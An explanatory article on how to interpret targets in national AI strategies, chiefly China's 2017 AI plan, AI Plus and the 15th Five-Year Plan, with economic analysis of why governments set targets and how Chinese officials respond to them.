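# How to Read Targets in National AI Strategies

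## What does a national AI strategy contain?

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for artificial intelligence across a whole country. China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published one of the best-known examples in July 2017. The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025, and Britain, India and Japan have similar documents. Their legal force varies. Legislatures pass some of them, while others are a cabinet's instructions to its own ministries or advice that no government has yet accepted. Most begin with why AI matters to the country, then set out what the country should achieve and by when, followed by a long list of work to do and a shorter part on who is responsible and where the money should come from.

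Foreign readers encounter many national AI strategies as a single figure in a news story, such as a Chinese AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. Such a figure is a target, which is a result a government says it wants, usually with a date and often a number. A government can set a target without trying hard to meet it or holding anyone responsible for missing it.

### Hopes, messages and money

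An aspiration is a statement of a desired outcome that nobody has a duty to deliver. A signal is a statement that a government makes to change how an audience acts, whether that audience is provincial officials, firms or a rival state. An allocation is money, staff, computing power or legal authority that the government has assigned to a goal. One sentence can be both an aspiration and a signal. A head of government who declares that the country will lead the world in AI is expressing a hope and also telling banks and mayors what sort of project the government will favour. Allocations are easier to spot because they produce visible changes, such as a new office in a ministry or a new grant to a laboratory.

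Forecasts, budgets and statements of intent can also look like targets. A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, and it can prove right even if the author does nothing. A budget authorises a sum for a purpose over a fixed period, often a year. A statement of intent reports what the leadership has decided to pursue and will make sacrifices for. Intent is hard to infer from a document because a government can publish a target without having made such a decision, or make the decision without publishing anything.

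### China's 2017 AI plan

China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 AI plan) contains nearly every kind of statement found in national AI strategies except a budget. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) provides the text in English. The State Council divided the plan's goals into three steps, each with a general description and two figures for the size of the industry.

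| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General goal | In step with advanced world levels | Some technologies and applications world-leading | World-leading overall; the world's primary AI innovation centre |
| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

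At the exchange rate of the time, 1 trillion yuan was about 150 billion US dollars.

The general goals are aspirations. The State Council attached no test to "in step with globally advanced levels", so officials in 2020 could largely choose whether to declare success. The yuan figures look firmer. They count the yearly value of the core AI industry, an official category, and imply that it would grow by about 22 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20 per cent a year after that. Related industries would need to grow by 38 per cent a year in the first period and 15 per cent a year in the second.

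But companies, not the State Council, would have to make those sales, and one of the plan's basic principles leaves the choice of technology to companies. The figures are therefore partly a forecast of what the market will do with official encouragement. The boundary of "core" is also loose, which matters a good deal when judging later whether the industry met the targets.

Goals take up little of the document. About three fifths of it is a list of tasks under six headings: basic theory, smart industry, public services, military-civilian cooperation, infrastructure and large research projects. One box lists eight areas of basic theory, including brain-inspired and quantum computing, and the next lists eight key technologies. Later tasks cover smart courts, smart fisheries, surgical robots and elder care. Most tasks start with a verb such as "explore", "encourage" or "promote", and very few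 have a number, a date or a responsible office. A list this broad works as a signal to many audiences at once.

The part of the plan titled "Resource Allocation" does not include a sum of money. In it, the State Council told officials to use existing funds, strengthen fiscal support, and draw in private capital through start-up funds and public-private projects. The closest the plan comes to an allocation is in its final part, where the State Council assigned authority. It set up an AI Plan Implementation Office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology, with an advisory committee for strategic questions, and ordered officials to name responsible units, draw up schedules and assess progress every year.

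### Where a Chinese document stands

The plan is vague partly because it is high in the hierarchy of Chinese planning documents, and lower-level officials are supposed to fill in what the higher documents leave open.

The Five-Year Plan is at the top. It covers the whole economy and treats AI as one subject among many. Under a planning law that China adopted in March 2026, the Communist Party's Central Committee first makes recommendations, the State Council then drafts the plan, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, reviews and approves it, according to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The round for 2026 to 2030 followed the same steps, starting with a Party document available in English as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).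 When the draft reached the legislature, the State Council's *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period* presented 20 main indicators as a way to carry out objectives the Party had already set.

State Council plans and "opinions" rank one level lower, and each deals with a single subject across the whole government. The 2017 AI plan has this rank. Despite the mild English word, an opinion is guidance that lower offices have to act on. *China's New AI Plan*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the State Council as the coordinating body for 26 ministries and 31 province-level governments, one step below the Party's Politburo.

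Ministries then write action plans, which are narrower and shorter-lived. Five months after the 2017 AI plan came out, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued one for 2018 to 2020. Its targets, given in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), were much easier to check than those in the 2017 plan. By 2020, Chinese speech recognition was to reach an average accuracy of 96 per cent, and translation between Chinese and English was to exceed 85 per cent. Chips for running neural networks in the cloud were to perform 128 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. An engineer could test any of these if there were agreement on the test data. Below the ministries, provinces, cities and counties write their own plans.

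Scholars and analysts differ over how much the ladder matters. The Tony Blair Institute points out that in 2006 the Chinese word for these plans changed from *jihua* to *guihua*, a shift from prescription towards guidance. English readers miss the change because both words are translated as "plan". Heilmann and Melton (2013), in *The Reinvention of Development Planning in China, 1993–2012*, argue against colleagues who consider the plans futile in a market economy. They find that planning remains central to almost every field of Chinese policy, with tiers of oversight and midterm reviews. The two views are largely compatible, since Beijing stopped setting output for much of the economy but kept a system for telling officials its priorities and checking on them.

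### Binding and anticipatory targets

Chinese planners label targets as either binding or anticipatory. Officials must deliver a binding target, while an anticipatory target states what the government expects or hopes for. Chapter 62 of the current Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, explains how the government handles each type. For binding targets, the authorities break responsibility down and assign it to particular regions and departments. For the others, which this English version calls "indicative" at that point, the government's job is to create favourable policy and legal conditions. The *Backgrounder* on the 2011 to 2015 plan by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, likewise describes anticipatory targets as soft ones for market forces to carry out with government support, so the distinction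 dates back at least to that plan.

An anticipatory number can therefore be far from the actual result even if no one disobeyed. In 2000, China's planners expected economic growth of 7 per cent a year until 2005. China Daily (2006) reported that growth averaged more than 9 per cent and that coal output was nearly double the planners' figure.

In the 15th Five-Year Plan, 8 of the 20 main indicators are binding and 12 are anticipatory. The binding ones concern schooling, carbon emissions, non-fossil energy, air and water quality, forests, and grain and energy production. None of the 20 is about AI itself. The closest is an anticipatory target to raise the core digital industries' share of the economy from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030. The target for research spending to grow by more than 7 per cent a year is also anticipatory.

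### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Two more recent documents now contain most of China's national AI policy. The first is AI Plus, a set of State Council opinions from August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy, public services and government. CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) has the full English text. The State Council addressed the opinions to all provincial governments and ministries and assigned coordination to the National Development and Reform Commission, the main planning agency. AI Plus covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's wellbeing, governance and global cooperation. Eight further items deal with what those fields need, such as models, data, computing power and skilled people.

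The numerical targets in AI Plus are for use rather than industry size. The "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. By 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society". The State Council did not specify what the percentages are of, which could be people, firms or devices on sale. ChinaTalk reads the first target as 70 per cent of the country. It finds no objective metric behind any of the goals and calls them more symbolic than rigorous, but expects them to push officials into writing programmes. The State Council also asked for more financial and fiscal support but left the amounts to others.

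China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026 and the government published it the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan.

The main AI passages are in chapters 12 to 14. Chapter 12 covers computing power, algorithms and data, and includes commitments to speed up national computing hubs, encourage government purchases of computing services, and lower computing costs for small firms. Chapter 13 incorporates the AI Plus initiative and lists its six fields in a box. Chapter 14 covers regulation, including algorithm registration, security assessment and rules on who owns AI output. The text also includes a short phrase about exploring paths to general AI, which foreign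 analysts have debated at length.

Those three chapters contain no numerical target for AI, not even the 70 and 90 per cent figures from AI Plus. Some of the wording is more cautious than a quick reading suggests. For "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, the commitment is to carry out feasibility studies. Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, judges the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics" in the same DigiChina collection. That is fair for the AI chapters, but less so for grain or air quality, where officials must meet numerical targets.

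Funding is decided separately. Under chapter 62 of the Five-Year Plan, medium-term fiscal planning and annual budgets are supposed to support the plan's tasks, and central funds should go first to its major projects. Being included in the plan therefore gives a ministry a good argument for funding, but the ministry still has to win the money. The research firm China Policy, in *Two Sessions*, considers the link between plans and budgets underdeveloped even in the new planning law.

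### The American plan

America's AI Action Plan came out about a month before AI Plus and, like it, is a plan from the top of government for departments to carry out. It grew out of an executive order that President Trump signed soon after taking office. The White House science office, the president's AI adviser David Sacks and the national security adviser led the work. Its headline goal, "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", is as aspirational as anything in the Chinese texts.

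Below that level, the two governments' documents differ. ChinaTalk describes the American plan as a list of recommendations that agencies will still have to negotiate over, but finds it much more detailed about which bureaucratic processes to use. For example, the White House proposed that the Bureau of Labor Statistics use data it already collects to study AI's effect on jobs, and that academics and start-ups get easier access to computing power through an existing national research programme. Readers can check whether agencies have done these things. The plan provides no new money, because only Congress can appropriate federal funds. Without a vote, agencies can only shift effort within their existing budgets.

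### A number without an owner

A figure sometimes circulates as a national target before any government has adopted it. On 30 November 2026 Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI, presented a blueprint to European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. One of its ten initiatives would raise Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15 per cent by 2030. That share would roughly triple if it is now about 5 per cent, as Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said in a speech reported by IAPP, a privacy professionals' association.

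Snabe's post is advisory, as the European Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence* shows. Von der Leyen praised the blueprint, but EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026) reports only that the Commission will review the recommendations. The News International's *EU unveils ‘industrial AI blueprint’ to lead global race* (2026) correctly described the blueprint as non-binding. Cuomo's *Commissione UE punta al 15% di capacità di calcolo al 2030* (2026), published the same day, presented 15 per cent of computing capacity by 2030 as the Commission's own target in its headline.

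*A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a coalition including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager had already proposed the same share and deadline in September. Outside experts and then an official adviser had proposed the figure within three months, but at the end of November no EU institution had yet adopted it.

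## Why do governments set targets they may miss?

Governments depend on companies for most of the results they name in their plans, from AI sales in China to computing capacity in Europe. A target can still be worth setting, because much of its effect comes before the deadline, as firms and officials respond to it. Economists know these effects best from industrial policy, which *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) defines as policy that explicitly aims to change the structure of economic activity for a public goal. Much of what national AI strategies contain fits that definition.

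### Coordinating investment

Some investments are profitable only if other firms invest too. Suppose one company could make AI chips and another could write the software that runs on them. Each project costs 10 billion yuan and brings in 15 billion if the other company goes ahead, but nothing if it doesn't. If both invest, each makes a profit of 5 billion. If each expects the other to hold back, neither invests, and both expectations come true. Economists call this a coordination failure.

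Solving this coordination problem need not cost the government anything, as Juhász and colleagues point out. A government could have the firms commit at the same moment, or guarantee each of them against loss. If each project is profitable when the other goes ahead, both make money and the government never pays out. Publishing a target is a looser way of doing the same thing. The chip company learns that the software company has heard the same message, and that ministries will probably favor both. The number doesn't have to be accurate. If a government names a market of 100 billion yuan and only 80 billion develops, both firms may still recover their costs.

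The drawback of a national target is that every firm hears it, so too many may act on it. China's planners named shipbuilding a strategic industry in their plan for 2006 to 2010. They wanted the country to become the world's largest shipbuilder within a decade and subsidised production, investment and new entrants. By 2009 the government had stopped encouraging firms to enter and was trying to consolidate the industry.

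### Disciplining firms that receive support

A firm can also take a subsidy and do very little with it. Alice Amsden, an economist at MIT, spent almost ten years studying more than thirty large businesses in South Korea and small machine-tool makers in Taiwan. In *East Asia's Challenge* (The American Prospect, 1990), she argued that fast-growing and slow-growing countries alike had subsidised industry and distorted prices, but on different terms. Governments in Latin America, Turkey and India mostly gave subsidies away, while those in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan demanded results in exchange.

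South Korea's government could withdraw cheap credit from firms. Park Chung Hee nationalised the banks soon after seizing power in 1961 and, as Amsden recounts in *Third World Industrialization*, steered foreign loans to chosen industries and even to particular firms. On the informal market, borrowers paid 15 to 20 per cent interest after inflation. Important borrowers paid the banks about a quarter of that, and the most favoured firms got foreign loans at rates below inflation. A firm that lost the government's favour could therefore end up paying several times as much to borrow.

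In return, officials and companies in almost every industry negotiated export targets. Exports were a good test because a firm could not meet the target by selling to a captive home market. Amsden found that the government generally punished poor performers and rewarded good ones, despite widespread corruption in handing out subsidies. *Industrialization Under New WTO Law* (Amsden, 1999) gives the example of the very profitable licences to set up a general trading company, which required a firm to meet criteria for the value of its exports, the range of countries it sold to and the complexity of its products.

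She called this arrangement a reciprocal control mechanism and, borrowing from engineering, listed four parts that any such mechanism needs. A sensor measures what is happening, an assessor compares the measurement with a standard, an effector changes behaviour if the two differ, and a communications network connects the other three. For a Korean exporter, these would be the export figures, the negotiated target, the officials who controlled credit and licences, and the offices that passed the information between them.

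A slogan such as "become a world leader in AI" comes with no agreed measure of progress and usually no way for the government to act on a shortfall. A year later, a firm that ignored the slogan and a firm that worked hard for it look much the same to the ministry. A checkable target with a penalty gives firms a reason to change their plans before the deadline.

Scholars disagree about how far economics guided the penalties. Amsden treated the Korean government's 1985 breakup of the Kukje conglomerate as an example of economic discipline, but other scholars have seen it as political punishment. She also thought the model was hard to copy because it depended on business and landed interests being too weak to resist the state.

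Discipline also requires a government to accept failures. Juhász and colleagues argue that officials need to be able to let losers go, not to pick winners reliably. The US Department of Energy guaranteed loans to the solar manufacturer Solyndra, which failed, and to Tesla, which became a giant. If the firms a government supports never miss a target, it is probably backing only safe projects. But officials kept supporting Solyndra long after its prospects were hopeless, which is why the review recommends clear benchmarks, close monitoring and an agreed way of changing course.

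### Drawing out information

Planners usually know less than the people they plan for. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the premise that a firm knows more than the central planner about what it can produce, which is a reason for planners to offer incentives instead of fixing output directly. Planners can learn some of what firms know by setting targets, first from the bargaining and then from the results. If every firm meets an easy target, the planner learns only that each could do at least that much. The planner learns more about firms' limits from a harder target that some of them miss.

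*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes a habit found almost everywhere in economic planning, where officials base the next target partly on the latest result. Doing well this year therefore makes next year harder, which economists call the ratchet effect. People who understand this may hide what they can do.

Suppose a factory can make at most 120 tonnes a year and its first target is 100. The director earns a bonus of 50,000 yuan each year the factory meets its target, and planners set each new target 2 tonnes above the previous year's output. If the director runs the factory at full capacity every year, it meets only the first target, because every later target is 122 tonnes, and the director earns one bonus. If the factory makes exactly its target each year instead, the director earns a bonus for eleven years, until the target rises above 120 tonnes.

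Paying the director a bonus for every extra tonne weakens the ratchet but doesn't remove it. Suppose planners pay 1,000 yuan for each tonne above the target and raise the next target by half of any excess. One extra tonne earns 1,000 yuan this year, but the higher targets cost the director 500 yuan next year, 250 the year after and 125 the year after that. The losses add up to nearly 1,000 yuan, so over a long career the extra tonne earns the director almost nothing.

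*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports laboratory experiments in which substantial ratchet effects nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market. Workers who can leave have less to fear from showing what they can do. A state factory or a county government answers to only one superior, so it lacks this protection.

### Why results gather just above the line

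In the first factory example, recorded output matches the target every year, although the factory could produce up to 20 per cent more. A reward for crossing a line has a similar effect even without a ratchet, because most of the gain comes from crossing it.

Chen (2025), in *Growth at the Margin*, compared growth with yearly targets in more than 300 Chinese cities over nearly two decades. Results just above the target were 1.5 to 2 times as common as they would have been without incentives to meet it. Falsified statistics could produce this pattern, so Chen also examined factories' energy use and pollution, which are harder to fake. Both jumped where cities just met their targets. Chen concluded that real activity accounted for more than 80 per cent of the effect, although some of the extra output went into unsold stock.

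Governments also tend to raise targets faster than they lower them. In *Taming Cycles*, Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) found that Chinese local governments raised their growth targets quickly in booms and lowered them cautiously when growth slowed. After 2010, many were therefore struggling to meet their targets. When a province fell one percentage point short, its infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4 per cent of GDP. Chang, Wang and Xiong estimate that such shortfalls added 14 per cent of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019. Over those years, national growth stayed within half a percentage point of the official target.

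Some of that pressure was deliberate. Provinces set higher growth targets than Beijing did, and cities set higher ones still. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) explains this pattern with a model in which senior officials use targets to show subordinates how much growth matters and to motivate them. The higher targets also leave room for some cities to fail. If a province aims for 6 per cent when Beijing wants 5, it can still satisfy Beijing when some of its cities miss their targets. An official may therefore have good reason to set a target that some subordinates will miss.

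China Briefing's *China's 2025 Local GDP Results and 2026 Targets* reports that more than half of China's regions missed their growth targets in 2025. Guangdong, the largest provincial economy, grew by 3.9 per cent against a target of around 5 per cent. *China's 31 Provinces Set Development Targets for 2026* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that the provinces then lowered their average target for 2026 only slightly, from 5.24 to 5.04 per cent.

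### Claiming credit

Politicians also set targets because announcing them is immediately popular, while any embarrassment over missing them comes years later and may fall on a successor. Juhász and colleagues allow for such motives by assuming that a government maximises λg + π, where g is economic performance, π is the purely political benefit of a policy, such as rewarding supporters, and λ is the weight the government gives to the economy. The smaller λ is, the more the decision depends on politics.

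A leader looking for credit will prefer a goal so vague that no one can show it was missed, such as the State Council's goal of being in step with advanced world levels in AI by 2020. But a goal that pleases voters or superiors can also be useful, because it may persuade both chip and software companies to invest.

### Plans that officials expect to revise

A missed target does less harm if everyone expects the plan to change. Heilmann and Melton describe Chinese planning since 1993 in roughly these terms, as a continuous cycle of drafting, testing, evaluating and revising policy that replaced the fixed blueprint. China Economic Review's *China's Latest Five Year Plan Could Be Its Last*, which draws on their analysis, notes that work on a Five-Year Plan can begin two years before publication. The cycle helped the Party's leaders keep influence over the economy while leaving more decisions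 to lower levels and more room for markets.

In such a cycle, reviewers compare results with the target, and a shortfall is a reason to change the method. Shipbuilding policy, for example, changed direction in 2009, before the plan that had promoted the industry ended. A foreign reader who treats the original target as a fixed promise will misjudge both the target and the later retreat from it.

In a published reply, *The Return of Planning in China*, the economist Barry Naughton accepted much of this account, including the link between planning and the evaluation of officials. He wanted more clarity about which instruments planners use and how these connect to results. He also warned that the revival of planning after 2003 may have distorted markets and made the economy less efficient.

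### Does industrial policy work?

Economists long tested industrial policy by comparing industries that received a lot of support with industries that received little. The heavily supported ones tended to do worse, and many economists concluded that the policies had failed. Juhász and colleagues use a small model to show why the comparison settles nothing. Growth in an industry is

g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s)

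where A is the industry's potential, s is the subsidy, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the market failure holding the industry back. The last term is the cost of running the subsidy, which climbs faster as the subsidy grows and is higher for a less capable government.

A well-meaning government gives the largest subsidies to the industries with the largest market failures. Because subsidies are costly, it only partly corrects those failures, so the industries with the most support still grow the slowest. A corrupt government that subsidizes its friends produces the same pattern, so an economist who sees only subsidies and growth cannot tell the two governments apart.

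Newer studies look for cases where an industry received support for reasons unrelated to its prospects. During the Napoleonic Wars, a blockade shielded some French regions from British cotton more than others. The better-protected regions built more mechanised spinning capacity, and the industry stayed there after the blockade ended. South Korea began its 1970s drive into heavy industry and chemicals for military reasons, when the World Bank and others would not fund it. Output and productivity rose in the targeted industries, and industries that bought from them also gained. A British scheme that subsidised investment in poor regions created jobs, but only at small firms, and it did not raise productivity.

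The review finds that industrial policy has usually moved resources in the direction the government wanted, often with large and lasting effects. It is much more favourable than the older literature, with two important qualifications. First, a government can move resources without moving them wisely, for example by expanding steel when the real market failure is in pharmaceuticals. Second, most of the new studies test whether a market failure exists, not whether a ministry can find and fix one. The review describes the Korean drive as almost certainly exceptional, and one study of steel across many countries found that support in developing countries hurt the exports of industries that use steel. These studies measure protection, subsidies and public investment, so they offer little evidence about what a published target adds.

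### Counting policies by the thousand

Researchers have recently begun to sort policy documents in bulk. For *Measuring Industrial Policy*, Juhász, Lane and Perez (2025) used entries from 2010 to 2022 in Global Trade Alert, a worldwide database of commercial policies. People labelled a random sample of entries by whether the description stated an industrial policy goal, and the team trained language models and simpler statistical models on those labels. In an earlier round of the project, the simplest model correctly sorted 96 per cent of entries outside its training data.

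More than a third of all entries in that round counted as industrial policy, and most of those came from rich countries. Almost 90 per cent of them were subsidies and export measures. Only 1.3 per cent were import tariffs, which economists had often used as a stand-in for industrial policy. According to the 2025 paper, governments also mostly support industries in which their countries are already strong. A target for such an industry is easier to meet than one for an industry the country has yet to build.

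Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, collected 3 million documents that Chinese central, provincial and city governments issued between 2000 and 2022, and used several large language models to identify about 770,000 industrial policies. To limit invented answers, they had the models quote the relevant passages, checked that the quotes appeared in the documents, and verified a random sample by hand. Targets appeared in 48 per cent of the policies, and around 21 per cent encouraged pilot schemes. Fiscal subsidies appeared in 41 per cent, so a researcher who tracked only subsidies would miss more than half of the policies.

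The team matched the documents to company records and found that firms in targeted industries received more subsidies, tax breaks and credit, and that many more firms entered those industries. The link with productivity was mixed and weak. Cities that copied the sectors chosen by pioneering cities often gained nothing or did worse. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) likewise finds that industrial policies imposed from above tend to fit local conditions poorly and contribute less to industrial growth.

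Both projects have limits that matter for reading AI plans. In the Global Trade Alert data, a subsidy to a single firm and a plan for a whole industry can each count as one policy. In the project's codebook, Juhász, Lane and colleagues told annotators to judge intentions from the policy descriptions, so the annotations record stated purposes and don't show whether leaders will make sacrifices for them. Fang and his colleagues left out texts that contained only general aspirations, so their 48 per cent is a share of documents that had at least one concrete measure.

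The number of policy documents can also rise when little has changed. Schindowski, Zenglein and Groenewegen-Lau (2026) complain in *Industrial Policy and Technology Linkages* that slogans such as the "new-type whole-of-nation system" often obscure Chinese schemes, and that many schemes refer to or extend earlier ones. Ten documents may therefore contain only one new decision. Fang's team needed company records to find out who had received money, and so would anyone reading a single plan.

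### Which targets to take seriously

A target deserves more weight if it has a measurable quantity, a named owner, a consequence for failure and a deadline that falls while the responsible officials are still in office. Korea could use export targets to discipline firms because both sides knew what to count. The AI Plus goal of 70 per cent "penetration" by 2027 has a date but no measurable quantity, because it does not define what the 70 per cent is a share of. The owner should also have some power over the result. It is much fairer to hold a ministry responsible for the computing centres it builds than for the yearly revenue of the country's AI companies.

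Consequences are the hardest of these to see from abroad, and the best evidence is usually whether anyone lost money, a licence or a job over an earlier target. Heavier penalties also give officials more reason to make the figure meet the target by any available means, so a strict target is better evidence of effort than of the underlying result.

People respond to deadlines they will have to face. In Chen's data, Chinese firms responded more strongly when their city was close to its annual growth target or had fallen behind earlier in the year. The last deadline in the State Council's 2017 AI plan was 2030, and Li Keqiang, the premier when it was published, left office in 2023.

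## How do Chinese officials respond to a national AI plan?

The 2017 AI plan came without a budget, so its effect depended on what lower-level officials chose to do with it. They had their own careers and local economies to consider. The ministries that wrote the plan also had interests, which shaped the text before it reached local officials.

### Bargaining over the text

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, examined the politics behind the plan twelve days after its release. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre contrasted the plan with the American moon landing, which had one simple goal. He compared it to a letter to Santa Claus, with little explanation of how anyone would achieve the items on it. He argued that the drafters included several sections, phrases and terms to soothe officials elsewhere in the bureaucracy, whose agreement such a document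 needs, and did not expect these passages to change policy.

In the same collection, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster concluded that the Ministry of Science and Technology and related science agencies had pushed for the plan, and that these bodies were losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The drafters had tied AI to almost every other notable science programme. They had given the leading role to a Party-state group on science reform, although a sometimes competing group oversaw internet policy. They had also put the new AI office inside the science ministry.

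Both arguments are inferences from the wording and from who stood to gain, since neither draws on accounts by people who helped draft the plan. Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan as a paper exercise, because officials had spent significant political capital on it and would put considerable resources into implementing it. Still, a topic's appearance in the plan is weak evidence that the leadership cares about it, since a line on smart fisheries, for example, may show only that some agency wanted it there.

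### From the State Council to a police budget

In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (MacroPolo, 2018), Matt Sheehan, an American researcher on Chinese AI policy, thought that the plan's tasks mattered more than its headline goals. Foreign observers had concentrated on the goals, which take up 530 words in English, while the tasks take up 6,704. A mayor can do something about sorting parcels with AI, but can do very little to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. Sheehan called the tasks a "wish list" and said the central government was inviting local officials to surprise it with items from the list.

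The incentive came from the Party's system for evaluating and promoting officials. Its scoring rules are not public, but Sheehan reasoned that the State Council's endorsement had made AI a new way for an official to stand out. An ambitious official would look through the list for something feasible locally, then use subsidies, government purchases or a demonstration project to make it happen.

Sheehan gave examples of projects that local authorities had publicly announced. A police branch in Changping, a district of Beijing, spent 2.75 million yuan (about 437,000 dollars) on software for tracking people on security cameras. In Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing, officials worked with the technology company Baidu on self-driving vehicles. A university in Shandong opened a research centre for medical and marine AI. An economic development zone in Nanjing announced an AI venture fund of 8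 billion yuan and research subsidies of 5 million yuan for each firm that set up there.

The Changping purchase shows how a national goal can lead a local government to buy something that no central official specifically ordered. For high-speed rail, by contrast, central officials planned the network, state-owned companies built most of it, and the government spent around 360 billion dollars on 13,670 miles of track. Some AI work was closer to the railway model, especially the drive to develop Chinese chips that met set specifications.

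Sheehan expected the wish list to waste perhaps tens of billions of dollars. He also thought it better suited to spreading proven technology than to producing scientific breakthroughs, which are hard to predict and do not reliably follow from more funding. It is also hard to know how many of the projects the plan caused. Sheehan has since acknowledged that officials sometimes use such plans to take credit for work already under way, though he still believes the 2017 plan had a real effect. Announced sums like the Nanjing fund may also exceed actual spending.

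### What the provinces kept

Provincial governments' priorities differed from the State Council's. *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh) draws on 580 provincial AI documents from 2017 to 2022 and compares the provinces' plans with the national one. The State Council used terms for international competition or competitiveness 14 times and "national security" 8 times. All the provincial plans together used them 11 and 4 times, and the plans of Beijing city, Shanghai and Jiangsu used neither.

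Some of that difference is unsurprising, since provinces do not run foreign policy. But provincial officials did write about rivalry between provinces. When Anhui's officials explained why the province needed an AI plan, they noted that other provinces already had one. Provincial officials also wrote far more about services, applications and companies than about basic theory, where the State Council had wanted major breakthroughs. They were most enthusiastic about the parts of the plan likely to bring local growth.

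The number of AI policies a province issues is a poor guide to its ability in AI. Khanal and colleagues rank the city of Beijing first among 30 provinces for both AI companies and AI universities, but it issued its general AI plan only in May 2023, later than any other province that had one. Guangxi, a poorer region on the border with Vietnam, published its plan in 2018 and issued 20 AI policies between 2017 and 2022, compared with Beijing's 13. Its leaders hoped that AI would strengthen the region's trade with South-East Asia. Richer provinces generally took longer, and the researchers suspect that some quick adopters mainly copied the central text to show loyalty.

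### Why each level raises the target

When each level of government raises the target it receives, as provinces and cities do with growth targets, the increases compound. Suppose the central government wants 100 units of something, and the province, city and county each add 10%. The province asks for 110, the city for 121 and the county for 133, a third more than the original target.

Economists call this top-down amplification, and Li and colleagues attribute it to competition for promotion. In their model, the central leader sets a growth target for the provinces, provincial leaders set targets for their cities, and city leaders decide how hard to work. One leader in each contest wins promotion. A leader's chance of winning is their score divided by the total score of all the leaders in the contest, and the score depends on both local growth and the target from above.

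A higher target makes differences in growth matter more for promotion. Suppose the score is 5 plus growth minus the target, and two cities grow by 8 and 7 per cent. If the target is 6 per cent, they score 7 and 6, which gives the leader of the faster city a 54 per cent chance of promotion. If the target is 10 per cent, they score 3 and 2, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. Both leaders therefore have a reason to work harder when the target is higher.

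But a superior can set the target too high. If *k* equally able leaders compete for a promotion worth *V*, each can expect to gain *V*/*k*. A leader may stop trying if the effort required outweighs that gain. The superior therefore does best to raise the target until subordinates are only just willing to compete. At that point, 1 per cent more growth raises a leader's score by 2*k*/(*k* − 1) per cent.

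That formula gives about 2.07 per cent for a contest among China's 31 provinces and 2.22 per cent for a contest among ten cities, roughly the number in an average province. A leader with fewer rivals has a better chance of winning and will accept more pressure. If the promotion rules are otherwise the same, the cities' target should be higher than the provinces'. By the same reasoning, the counties' target should be higher still, since an average city has only eight or nine counties. The ratchet effect gives officials a reason to keep their promises modest, but competition for promotion pushes them to promise more.

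The evidence on economic growth targets largely fits. In five-year plans since 1986, provinces generally set growth targets 10 to 30 per cent above the national one. From 2004 to 2015, cities' yearly targets were typically 2 to 3 percentage points above their provinces'. Local officials also responded quickly when national leaders changed their message. After Deng Xiaoping's 1992 tour in support of market reform, the central government raised its growth target from 6 to 8.5 per cent, and the provinces raised their average from 6.83 to 10.37 per cent. Xi Jinping told officials in 2014 to adapt to slower growth. By 2016, 84 per cent of provinces had yearly targets above the national one, down from 100 per cent in 2012.

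The model's explanation that amplification comes from the number of rivals has weaker support. Li and colleagues found that each extra economically important city lowered a province's five-year growth target by about 0.13 percentage points, as the model predicts. When they counted all cities equally, the effect was only 0.03 points and not distinguishable from zero. They also tested whether officials set high targets to show loyalty, and found no clear sign that city leaders with higher targets of their own were more likely to win promotion. That suggests the tactic does not help their careers, but officials may still try it.

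### Adding up the AI targets

The rise was much larger for AI. The British innovation foundation Nesta found that more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 AI policies by the end of 2018. The local targets for the core AI industry in 2020 added up to 429 billion yuan, nearly three times the national target of 150 billion. Cities such as Hangzhou and Hefei had started their own AI policies before the State Council's plan, so not all of this was a response to it.

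Khanal and colleagues arrived at almost the same total, 432 billion yuan, from 13 provinces. Beijing, Zhejiang, Chongqing and Hubei had set targets for later years, so the researchers estimated their figures by working backwards using growth rates. Shanghai's target was for "important" AI industry instead of "core". Without those five, the total falls to 142 billion yuan, which is still almost the whole national target. The remaining eight provinces include only one of China's three leading AI centres, Guangdong.

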